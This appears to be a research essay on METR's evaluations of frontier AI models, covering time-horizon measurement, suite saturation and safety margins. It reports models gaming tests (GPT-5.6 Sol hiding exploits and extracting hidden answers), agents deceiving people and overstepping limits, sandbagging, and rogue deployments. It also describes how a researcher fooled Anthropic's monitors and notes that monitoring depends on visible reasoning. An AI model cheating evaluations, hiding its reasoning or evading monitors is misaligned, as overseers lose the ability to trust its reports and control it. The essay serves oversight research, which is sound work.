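A time-horizon limit in hours is a poor guide to the danger that a model will weaken a safety test. The model could do this by changing a few lines of code, which might take a person minutes. The hard parts are choosing a change that matters and keeping it unnoticed. A model with a two-hour horizon may be too unreliable to do both repeatedly, as METR argued about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but one success could be enough if nobody reviews the code.

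METR expected careful checking to keep AI from making researchers ten times as fast. A company that checks less to gain speed removes that obstacle, but also makes sabotage easier to hide. Kwa notes that researchers who gain enough speed from AI may no longer have time to read any of its code. To judge the risk of sabotage, an evaluator therefore needs to know how the company reviews its models' work and how the models tend to behave. METR examined both in its separate review of Anthropic's sabotage report, where the argument did not depend on an upper limit in hours on the models' time horizons.

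## What happens when a model outgrows the task suite

METR can put an upper limit on a model's time horizon only if its task suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. A suite with too few such tasks is saturated. By the spring of 2026, METR's suite was nearly saturated for the strongest models, so METR had to judge them increasingly on other evidence.

### How saturation affects the estimate

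Scores on an ordinary benchmark stop rising when it saturates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score higher without cheating.

A time horizon has no such maximum. It is the task length at which the model's fitted success rate falls to 50%, and if the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that length is longer than any task in the suite. Suppose a suite has ten two-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks, and a model solves eight of the two-hour ones. METR's formula then gives these horizons for different numbers of 16-hour tasks solved.

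| 16-hour tasks solved | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 10 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 38 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 420 hours |
| 8 of 10 | none, because the curve never falls |

Each row differs from the one above it by a single task. The fifth success adds six hours to the horizon and the seventh adds more than 380 hours, because the curve is by then so flat that it crosses 50% almost five doublings beyond the longest task.

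The upper end of the confidence interval rises even sooner. METR's bootstrap draws task families at random, and any given family is missing from about 37% of the resamples. If only two unsolved long tasks from different families kept the curve from flattening, both would be missing from about 13% of the resamples, and the upper end, which is the 97.5th percentile, would come from those. The suite can therefore stop providing a meaningful upper limit while the central estimate still looks reasonable. With four such tasks, all four would be missing from only about 2% of the resamples, too few to set the upper end.

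Faulty tasks cause the opposite error, because they lower the measured horizon no matter how capable the model is. As models solve more of the valid tasks, faulty ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures. An evaluator whose suite is nearly saturated therefore has to inspect those failures by hand.

### The composite agent

METR checked for saturation in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It acknowledged that models failed relatively few of the tasks but was still confident that meaningfully higher scores were possible. Its evidence was a composite agent that matches the best real agent on every task.

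Since a real agent had produced each result, METR took the composite's horizon of roughly 10 to 15 hours as a lower bound on the longest horizon the suite could legitimately measure. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was far below that.

That was a good answer for the model METR was testing, but the projection for future models extended to longer time horizons. METR's worst case for April 2026 was already within the composite's range, and its 20-hour ceiling was above that range. METR had not shown that its suite could distinguish a 20-hour model from a 40-hour one. If OpenAI's models had improved as fast as the worst case allowed, METR might have been unable to check whether they were still under the ceiling.

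Most of the tasks METR used to estimate its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report. METR knew it needed longer tasks and added some in its January suite.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

The added tasks helped for about one generation of models. They brought the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 down to 2.3 times the central estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of about 5 to 66 hours, so its upper limit was 5.5 times the central estimate.

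METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February and first reported its horizon as 14.5 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected the mistake in its fitting program, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The drop from 14.5 to 12 hours is about 17%, so the correction probably accounts for it.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that with one more or one fewer task, METR might have measured something like 8 or 20 hours instead of 14.5. Either difference would have been larger than the correction. Lee concluded that nobody could tell from the chart whether progress had really sped up in early 2026 or whether the apparent acceleration was a statistical artifact.

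The lower end of the interval was still useful for judging whether the model had improved. But an inability argument depends on the upper end, which was 66 hours, more than three times the ceiling METR had adopted for OpenAI's models three months earlier.

METR's May estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so the estimate partly reflects where the suite stopped being informative. It is not a firm minimum for the model either, because the interval starts at 8.5 hours. The interval is proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this offers little reassurance. Resampling uses only the tasks in the suite, so it can't show how Mythos Preview would have done on 40-hour tasks that METR did not have.

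METR had the same problem with Claude Mythos 5 in June. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that every public model tested by METR had failed. METR could not establish an upper bound and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

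METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread nuanced instructions in some difficult tasks. In a more open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The results were also consistent with roughly on-trend improvement, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic supported that interpretation.

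These observations are relevant to multi-week research, where one bad choice of metric can waste days. But they come from a handful of attempts, and METR didn't estimate how often such mistakes happened or how quickly they were becoming rarer. METR said that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

Later in June, METR encountered both saturation and cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

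| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting cheats as successes instead of failures lengthened the horizon by a factor of 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and by a factor of at least 24 for Sol. Sol cheated more, but the factor was larger mainly because so few long tasks were left to constrain the curve. Rescoring some of them as successes made the curve nearly flat, as in the last rows of the example above. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The resulting upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, shows that the remaining data barely constrained the curve and is no reason to think that Sol could carry out a five-year project.

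METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. The 11.3-hour estimate follows METR's standard method, and it looks plausible because it falls between two trend predictions. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 3 hours 57 minutes on the same suite, a seven-month doubling time predicts about 8 hours for late June, and a 3.6-month doubling time predicts about 16. But an evaluator who chooses an estimate because it fits the trend can't then use it as evidence that the model is on trend.

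METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It believed, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

This evidence is weaker than a sound measurement would have been. It shows that Sol resembled the best existing models, so it is reassuring only if those models could not automate research. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were among the strongest, and METR had no reliable upper limit on either model's time horizon. However, METR had seen how such models behaved in use, and if one of them had been able to take over AI research entirely, its developer would very probably have noticed. That is a good reason to accept the conclusion about Sol, but this reasoning works best for models that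 people have already used for some time.

The comparison would also become less reliable if METR repeated it from one model to the next. Even if each model is only slightly better than the last, the latest can be far more capable than the first, and an evaluator needs an absolute scale to notice the total gain. The long-term trend does not solve this problem, because it predicts what an ordinary successor could do and so cannot help an evaluator recognise an unusual one.

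METR's conclusion about Sol was narrower than its November 2025 conclusion, which covered a tenfold speed-up of researchers, rogue replication and the models OpenAI might build over the next six months. METR ruled out Sol fully automating AI research or reaching the Critical threshold, but drew no conclusion about rogue replication or later models. The narrower claim suits the weaker evidence, but it does not address partial automation.

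### Claude Opus 5.5 and evidence from the developer

By September, METR was relying on the developer for much of its main evidence. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) used its own tests to complement these sources. In its 2025 evaluations, METR had relied mainly on its own measurement, with the developer's assurances as supporting evidence.

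Three weeks later, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5. It asked whether using the model now would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. Neither question is stated in hours. METR called the evaluation preliminary, and did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies or to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

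METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments.

A speedrun suits very capable models because it has no pass mark. A better agent can always find a faster way to train the model, so scores can keep improving after agents have beaten most people. But a faster run is hard to convert into an amount of research. METR (2026) wrote in July that the size of AI contributions to problems like this is hard to compare with human effort, and that published reports are biased towards successes. The competition also sets the goal in advance, so it doesn't test whether an agent can decide what is worth optimising, as researchers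 must.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above Mythos 5.1's level in AI research and remained far from being able to replace the company's scientists and engineers. It said its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that the external testing was consistent with this. In early November, after seeing much more internal information, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. Both findings can be true, because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration and a recent doubling may not yet count as sustained. Still, no test of a finished model could have answered METR's second question, which was about the company's past work.

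METR had also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 by then. It recorded its observations on 23 September, before it completed the study of Anthropic's research. METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1", an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgement mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. The reasoning it had used for Sol was less helpful here, because evidence about an earlier model gives little reassurance about one that is substantially more capable.

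### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR could restore the upper limit on the horizon by building tasks that the new models fail, but timing programmers on long tasks is expensive. METR pays them at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At the same rate, two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would cost at least $160,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would accept work lasting several weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs.

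METR published results on a harder set of tasks on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR still rated a task's difficulty by how long it took human testers. The additions include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the tasks with checkable answers. They also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

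The new tasks let METR estimate a horizon in a range where the old suite had given only "at least 16 hours". The estimate's accuracy depends on the human times, which were already least certain for the longest tasks. If those times could be wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for the earlier suite, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside horizons, especially when a suite adds longer tasks. These plots can show whether human time still predicts how hard a task is for AI.

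METR also tested judgement, which a program cannot easily score. It asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its researchers rated none of the designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work is needed to understand what models can do.

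Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

The two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's practical work, 17 points below Fable. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in practical work. This bears on METR's conclusion that Sol was not significantly more capable than its rivals, which METR inferred from benchmark scores.

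### Whether longer tasks restore the argument

Longer tasks make it possible to measure time horizons again, but the results no longer support the argument METR made in 2025. That argument depended on horizons staying below 20 hours. The best public models have horizons of 27 hours, and more precise measurement would not bring that figure below 20.

METR could try to defend a higher ceiling. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best public models' 27-hour horizon would pass Rein's 40-hour mark in about two months and reach about 86 hours in six. If developers also have equally capable models 60 days before the public does, the figure becomes about 126 hours, before allowing for error in the 27-hour estimate. METR would then have to argue that a model able to do half of all three-week software projects could neither automate AI research nor replicate on its own. Its 2025 reasons would not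 be enough, because they drew on experience with much weaker agents.

METR would also need tasks well above the new ceiling to show that a model was below it. The longest tasks in the January suite took about 30 hours, and its measurements became unreliable at about half that length. By the same proportion, measuring a 126-hour horizon would require some tasks of about 240 hours, or six working weeks. One human attempt at such a task would cost nearly $12,000 at METR's minimum rate. Each further doubling of the horizon would double the length of the tasks and the time needed to calibrate them.

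The tests of judgement suggest a different inability argument, that models can't take over AI research because they are poor at deciding what to study and whether the results are any good. This argument bears more directly on the danger than a count of hours does, and it could hold even if models completed very long programming projects. But if every model fails a test completely, the test doesn't show how close any of them came to passing. METR's staff considered a whole set of evaluation designs useless, which left METR with no curve to extrapolate, so it could not say whether the first useful design was six months or three years away. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

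Poor research judgement would also rule out only the full automation of AI research, since people at an AI company can choose the questions and leave most of the programming to agents. An AI trying to replicate itself might need little research judgement, though it would need other kinds of judgement, such as knowing when investigators were close to finding it.

METR's current proposal for assessing the risk of losing control relies much less on what a model fails to do in tests. METR asks what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models' alignment, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. It also asks whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress on capabilities. A developer could answer these questions even for a model that had solved every task in METR's suite, but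 METR would need access to the developer's internal records to check the answers.

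## How large a margin a safety claim needs

A claim that a model is too limited to be dangerous can fail in two ways. The evaluator may have underestimated the model, or the developer may build a much stronger one before anyone repeats the tests. The margin between the measured horizon and the dangerous one has to be wide enough to cover both.

Readers can judge whether it is wide enough only if the evaluator gives them four things:

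1. a danger level fixed before testing;
2. an upper bound on the model's ability;
3. an allowance for errors, including errors that share a cause;
4. a date on which the claim expires.

### What METR's 2025 reports supplied

The danger level has to be set before the score is known, because anyone who knows the score can place the level just above it. This can happen without bad faith. METR (2024) wrote that when a model reaches a threshold of concern, the right response is often to pause and build better tests, since the danger may not be real. But developers would then have intense pressure and ample opportunity to design new tests that give the result they want. METR saw creating accountable and transparent procedures for changing tests and thresholds as a key challenge.

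In November 2025 METR described its two dangers in words, such as AI making researchers more than ten times as fast, but did not give a danger level in hours. It said only that its 20-hour ceiling was "still below what we consider necessary" for a catastrophe through either threat model. The August conclusion about GPT-5 also gave no danger level in hours, only the phrase "with some margin".

There were good reasons for not stating a dangerous time horizon. Nobody knew what it was, and an invented number would have looked more precise than the evidence allowed. Knowing that 20 hours is safe is also enough to judge models with shorter horizons. The omission matters once models pass 20 hours, because a reader of the November report can't tell whether a model with a 27-hour horizon is far below the danger level, just below it or above it.

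In November, METR gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes, a worst case that allowed for chance in the choice of tasks and for a range of past growth rates. It did not allow for errors in the times recorded for humans on the tasks or for a better scaffold, and METR examined cheating and faulty tasks separately. METR said it wanted to consider a wider range of uncertainties in future projections.

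The November conclusion's clearest improvement over the August one was that it had an expiry date. It covered six months, ending on 19 May 2026. The August conclusion, on GPT-5, had no calendar date because it covered further improvement no greater than that from o3 to GPT-5.

### The margin in months

Since horizons keep growing, it helps to convert the margin into time. The formula that METR's projection uses can be solved for the number of months until a developer's best model reaches 20 hours:

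months left = D · log₂(20 h / H) − lead

H is the horizon of the newly released model and D is the doubling time in months. The logarithm gives the number of doublings between H and 20 hours. The lead is how long the developer had an equally capable model before the release. METR assumed a lead of 60 days, or about two months.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would have to double 2.89 times to reach 20 hours. At four months per doubling, that would take 11.6 months, and subtracting the two-month lead leaves 9.6 months. The table gives the result for other starting horizons and growth rates.

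| Starting horizon | Months left, doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min (METR's estimate) | 18.2 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 h 15 min (cheats count as successes, seven faulty tasks removed) | 11.5 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 5 h 50 min (upper end of METR's main interval) | 10.4 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 17.4 h (upper end of the interval around 5 h 15 min) | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.3 |

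METR needed a margin of six months. Its central estimate of the time horizon leaves that margin at all three growth rates, but the upper end of its interval does so only at the slowest rate. METR's own worst case showed a larger margin because it estimated growth from several years of OpenAI's models, including the period before 2024, when growth was slower.

The negative numbers in the last row mean that OpenAI could already have had an unreleased model with a time horizon above 20 hours on the day it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That result combines several pessimistic assumptions. The calculation counts every successful cheat as real ability, removes seven tasks after a review that looked only for unfair failures, takes the top of the resulting interval, and then adds two months of growth. Each step is reasonable for a cautious evaluator, but they are unlikely to all be right.

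The real danger level may also be well above 20 hours. Doubling the level adds one doubling time to every entry in the table. Rein said METR would become much more concerned at a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week. If that were the danger level, a four-month doubling time would leave 9.1 months at the upper end of the main interval and 2.8 months even in the 17.4-hour case.

Each extra month of lead reduces the margin by a month. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. METR's assumption of 60 days was therefore realistic, but not especially cautious. If the lead were four months, the margin at the upper end of the main interval would be only 3.1 months at the four-month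 doubling time.

The same formula gives the highest starting horizon that supports a six-month claim. With a two-month lead, the model's horizon must stay below 20 hours through eight months of growth. It can therefore start at about 9 hours if horizons double every seven months, 5 hours if they double every four, and 4 hours 17 minutes if they double every 3.6. METR's measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have been too low by a factor of 3.4, 1.9 or 1.6, respectively, before the claim failed.

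### Whether to multiply the errors

Some known sources of error are about as large as those factors. The measured horizon could be too low by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction. Counting cheats as successes multiplies it by 1.4, removing the seven faulty tasks multiplies it by 1.3, and a better scaffold might multiply it by 1.5.

Multiplying all four gives a factor of about 6, which would put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's true horizon near 17 hours. This calculation is right only if every error is as large as possible and in the same direction. If the errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, an evaluator would add the squares of their logarithms and take the square root. The combined factor would then be about 2.8 and the horizon about seven and a half hours. That is still above 5 hours, the longest horizon a six-month claim allows if the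 doubling time is four months.

Neither rule quite fits cheating and faulty tasks. An evaluator has to decide how to score them, so they are not random errors that might cancel out. They also reinforce each other. Multiplying the separate effects of the two changes gives a factor of 1.8, but when METR made both, the horizon rose by a factor of 1.9. This is probably because few failures on long tasks remain after the first change, so the second flattens the curve more than it would alone.

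An evaluator can't say how wide the margin should be without first saying how it chose the danger level. If it inferred the level from earlier agents measured on the same scale, the error in the human times cancels out, and the product of the remaining factors is 2.7. If it set the level in real working time, that error counts in full and the product is 6.

Several checks can fail at once if they share a source of error. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not hiding ability partly because its time horizon was ordinary, its gains on other benchmarks were modest and its reasoning transcripts were clean. A model that recognised tests and knew how to hold back could have produced all three results. OpenAI's forecast from training compute was valuable because the model could not influence it. One such independent source is more useful to an evaluator than several more tests that the same deception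 would defeat.

### Equal steps in hours and equal steps in ability

Stating a margin as "17 hours" or "a factor of seven" suggests that an hour or a doubling represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. A thermometer has it because a rise of one degree is the same increase in heat at any temperature. But someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores four.

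METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If hours measured ability directly, the step between them would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd. For the 80% horizon, the step is only about 40% as large as all the progress before it, and Lewis concedes that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend.

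Lewis suspects that time horizons grow exponentially because of the way people work. On this account, the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder, and a less able person takes a constant multiple of a more able person's time. If so, the horizon of a steadily improving model will grow exponentially. Lewis points out that the logarithm of the horizon closely follows the share of METR's tasks that a model solves, with each doubling worth about six percentage points. By that rule, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 17 points short of a 20-hour horizon, which sounds much smaller than a factor of seven. If its true horizon was at the upper end of METR's interval, it was only 11 points short, or a factor of three and a half.

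Lewis does not think the logarithm gives the true scale either. For an autopilot, eliminating the last few errors may be all that matters, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it usually failed.

This objection barely weakens a margin expressed in months. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the apparent size of the gap, but if the models stay in the same order, a developer's models still reach the 20-hour point on the same date. Lewis also accepts that scores can usually show which of two models is better. Scores can therefore still support a claim that a model is below a danger level, but not a claim that it is "only a seventh of the way there".

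The objection casts more doubt on the growth rate. Lewis suggests that part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 came from the task suite, which combines very short tasks with the longer HCAST tasks. The HCAST tasks seem to separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply, so models improving at a constant rate would appear to speed up as they moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Lewis calls the evidence for a similar effect in Epoch AI's index "far from conclusive". But if the explanation is right, a doubling time measured on tasks of one to eight hours may not hold on the next collection of longer tasks, and every entry in the table depends on that doubling time.

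The autopilot example also matters for METR's two threat models, rogue replication and AI R&D automation. An AI that has to evade investigators for months needs to be reliable, so doubling its time horizon may help it little if it still often makes serious mistakes. An AI that searches for faster training methods can benefit from an occasional success. The same number of doublings may be more than enough margin for rogue replication and too little for AI R&D automation, so each threat model needs its own danger level.

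### Margins in the EU Code and company policies

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and lists loss of control among the risks companies must assess. Companies that sign the code define measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one the model has not reached, and decide which levels are acceptable, a decision that must include a safety margin.

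The Code requires a margin that suits the risk but does not specify its size. The margin must allow for limits and changes in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include improvements in a model after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out its full ability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments.

METR's 20-hour ceiling covered the first of these examples explicitly and the second in part. The third would have been a reason for a wider margin, because METR's staff and other close observers underestimated how fast the longest horizons would grow in 2026. A company could satisfy the Code with a twofold or tenfold margin if it could justify the choice, so the Code is more useful as a checklist than as a standard for how large the margin should be.

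Some companies' own policies have specified numerically when to retest a model. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for full retesting after a fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. METR later recommended limits on inputs like these because a company can know the inputs before it trains a model. These limits determine how often to test, but the margin is adequate only if a model can't go from a passing score to a dangerous level between two rounds.

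OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses a "High" threshold and, above it, a "Critical" one. One way to reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. The High threshold gives the company a warning, but the framework does not state the distance between the two thresholds in months or computing power.

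Anthropic's present policy also has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it by 15 July, while the risk of catastrophe was still low. A warning threshold should work this way, with models able to cross it while the danger is still some way off. But the warning helps only if the company notices in time, and METR's assessment appeared almost four months after 15 July.

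A margin is meant to give a company time to add safeguards or pause, so it is less useful if the company has not decided in advance how to use that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

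### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's later safety arguments do not depend on an upper limit in hours. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment in high-stakes settings with eight claims. Three of these claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from the remaining kinds of misalignment. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

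The strength of the claim about undiscovered misalignment depends heavily on whether the pieces of evidence for it are independent. Anthropic supports the claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and tests of their alignment. Each argument alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic concludes that together they make it "very unlikely".

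Suppose, for illustration, that each of four checks would miss a severely misaligned model 30% of the time. If the checks were independent, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if one misaligned model in ten could recognise and pass every check, the four together would miss at least 10% of misaligned models. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of danger in the report's limitations, which say that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

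In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

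The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, without the broad access METR had for its study of Anthropic's research. They could judge how well the report supported its conclusion, but could not look for better evidence inside the company.

Their verdict means that Anthropic's argument, though built largely on alignment and safeguards, still depended mostly on the models' limited capability. By then it had become difficult to measure what the models could not do. METR's suite was nearly saturated, and so, according to the commentary on the risk report, were Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the models were limited enough, but a reader still does not know how much stronger a model would have to be for them to disagree. If limited capability is the main protection,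 every new model reduces the margin unless alignment or safeguards improve as well.

### METR's proposal for assessing loss of control

METR published its first *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May 2026, the day its six-month claim about OpenAI expired. The report replaces the ceiling in hours with a description of what AI agents inside the four participating companies could do without being caught or stopped.

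METR studied the danger of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In its progress report for that spring, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not, it concluded, have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR also concluded that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the following months.

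METR based these conclusions on evidence about what agents could do, what they would try to do, and what the companies would catch. To assess what agents could do, METR used six benchmarks, information about how the companies use their agents, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent, and those weaknesses bear more directly on a rogue deployment than a time horizon does.

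METR looked for evidence about motives in incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

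A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and tried to defeat its monitoring of AI agents, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they need written reasoning to solve difficult problems and monitors can read it.

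This approach has several advantages over a time horizon. The danger level is a recognisable event, a rogue deployment that survives a serious investigation, so nobody has to translate it into hours. A company can also widen the margin by improving its monitoring, even as its models become more capable. METR tests the internal models directly, so it doesn't have to guess how far they are ahead of the company's public releases. METR says the breadth of its analysis and access let it describe the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

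METR collected the report's evidence between 16 February and 16 March, so the evidence was two months old at publication, as long as the lead METR had assumed for OpenAI. The report warned about the coming months but gave no exact expiry date. Much of its reassurance about both motives and monitoring comes from models' written reasoning. If models learned to keep their plans out of that text, the reassurance about both would fail together.

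In its proposal for future assessments, METR keeps the questions about alignment and control, and would work with developers to produce and publish the evidence. Checking whether training suppresses signs of worse misalignment would address the common weakness just described. METR would also ask how much AI is accelerating the developer's progress.

How long a safety claim can last depends on how fast horizons grow. If they double every two months instead of every four, the apparent margin of 9.6 months for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shrinks to 3.8. No test of the finished model would reveal this change. METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, is the first example of an outside evaluator measuring such a change from within a company.

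Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even a few months ahead. Companies' alignment scores may show only that training has taught their models to do well on the tests. Cotra worries that the science does not yet support talk of outside groups "auditing" safety claims, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to confirm or refute.

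Safety claims that cover shorter periods would require less forecasting, but they would also require faster assessments. METR spent eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic's research. If every assessment took that long and every claim lasted three months from publication, METR would have to begin each new assessment about two weeks after publishing the last to avoid a gap.
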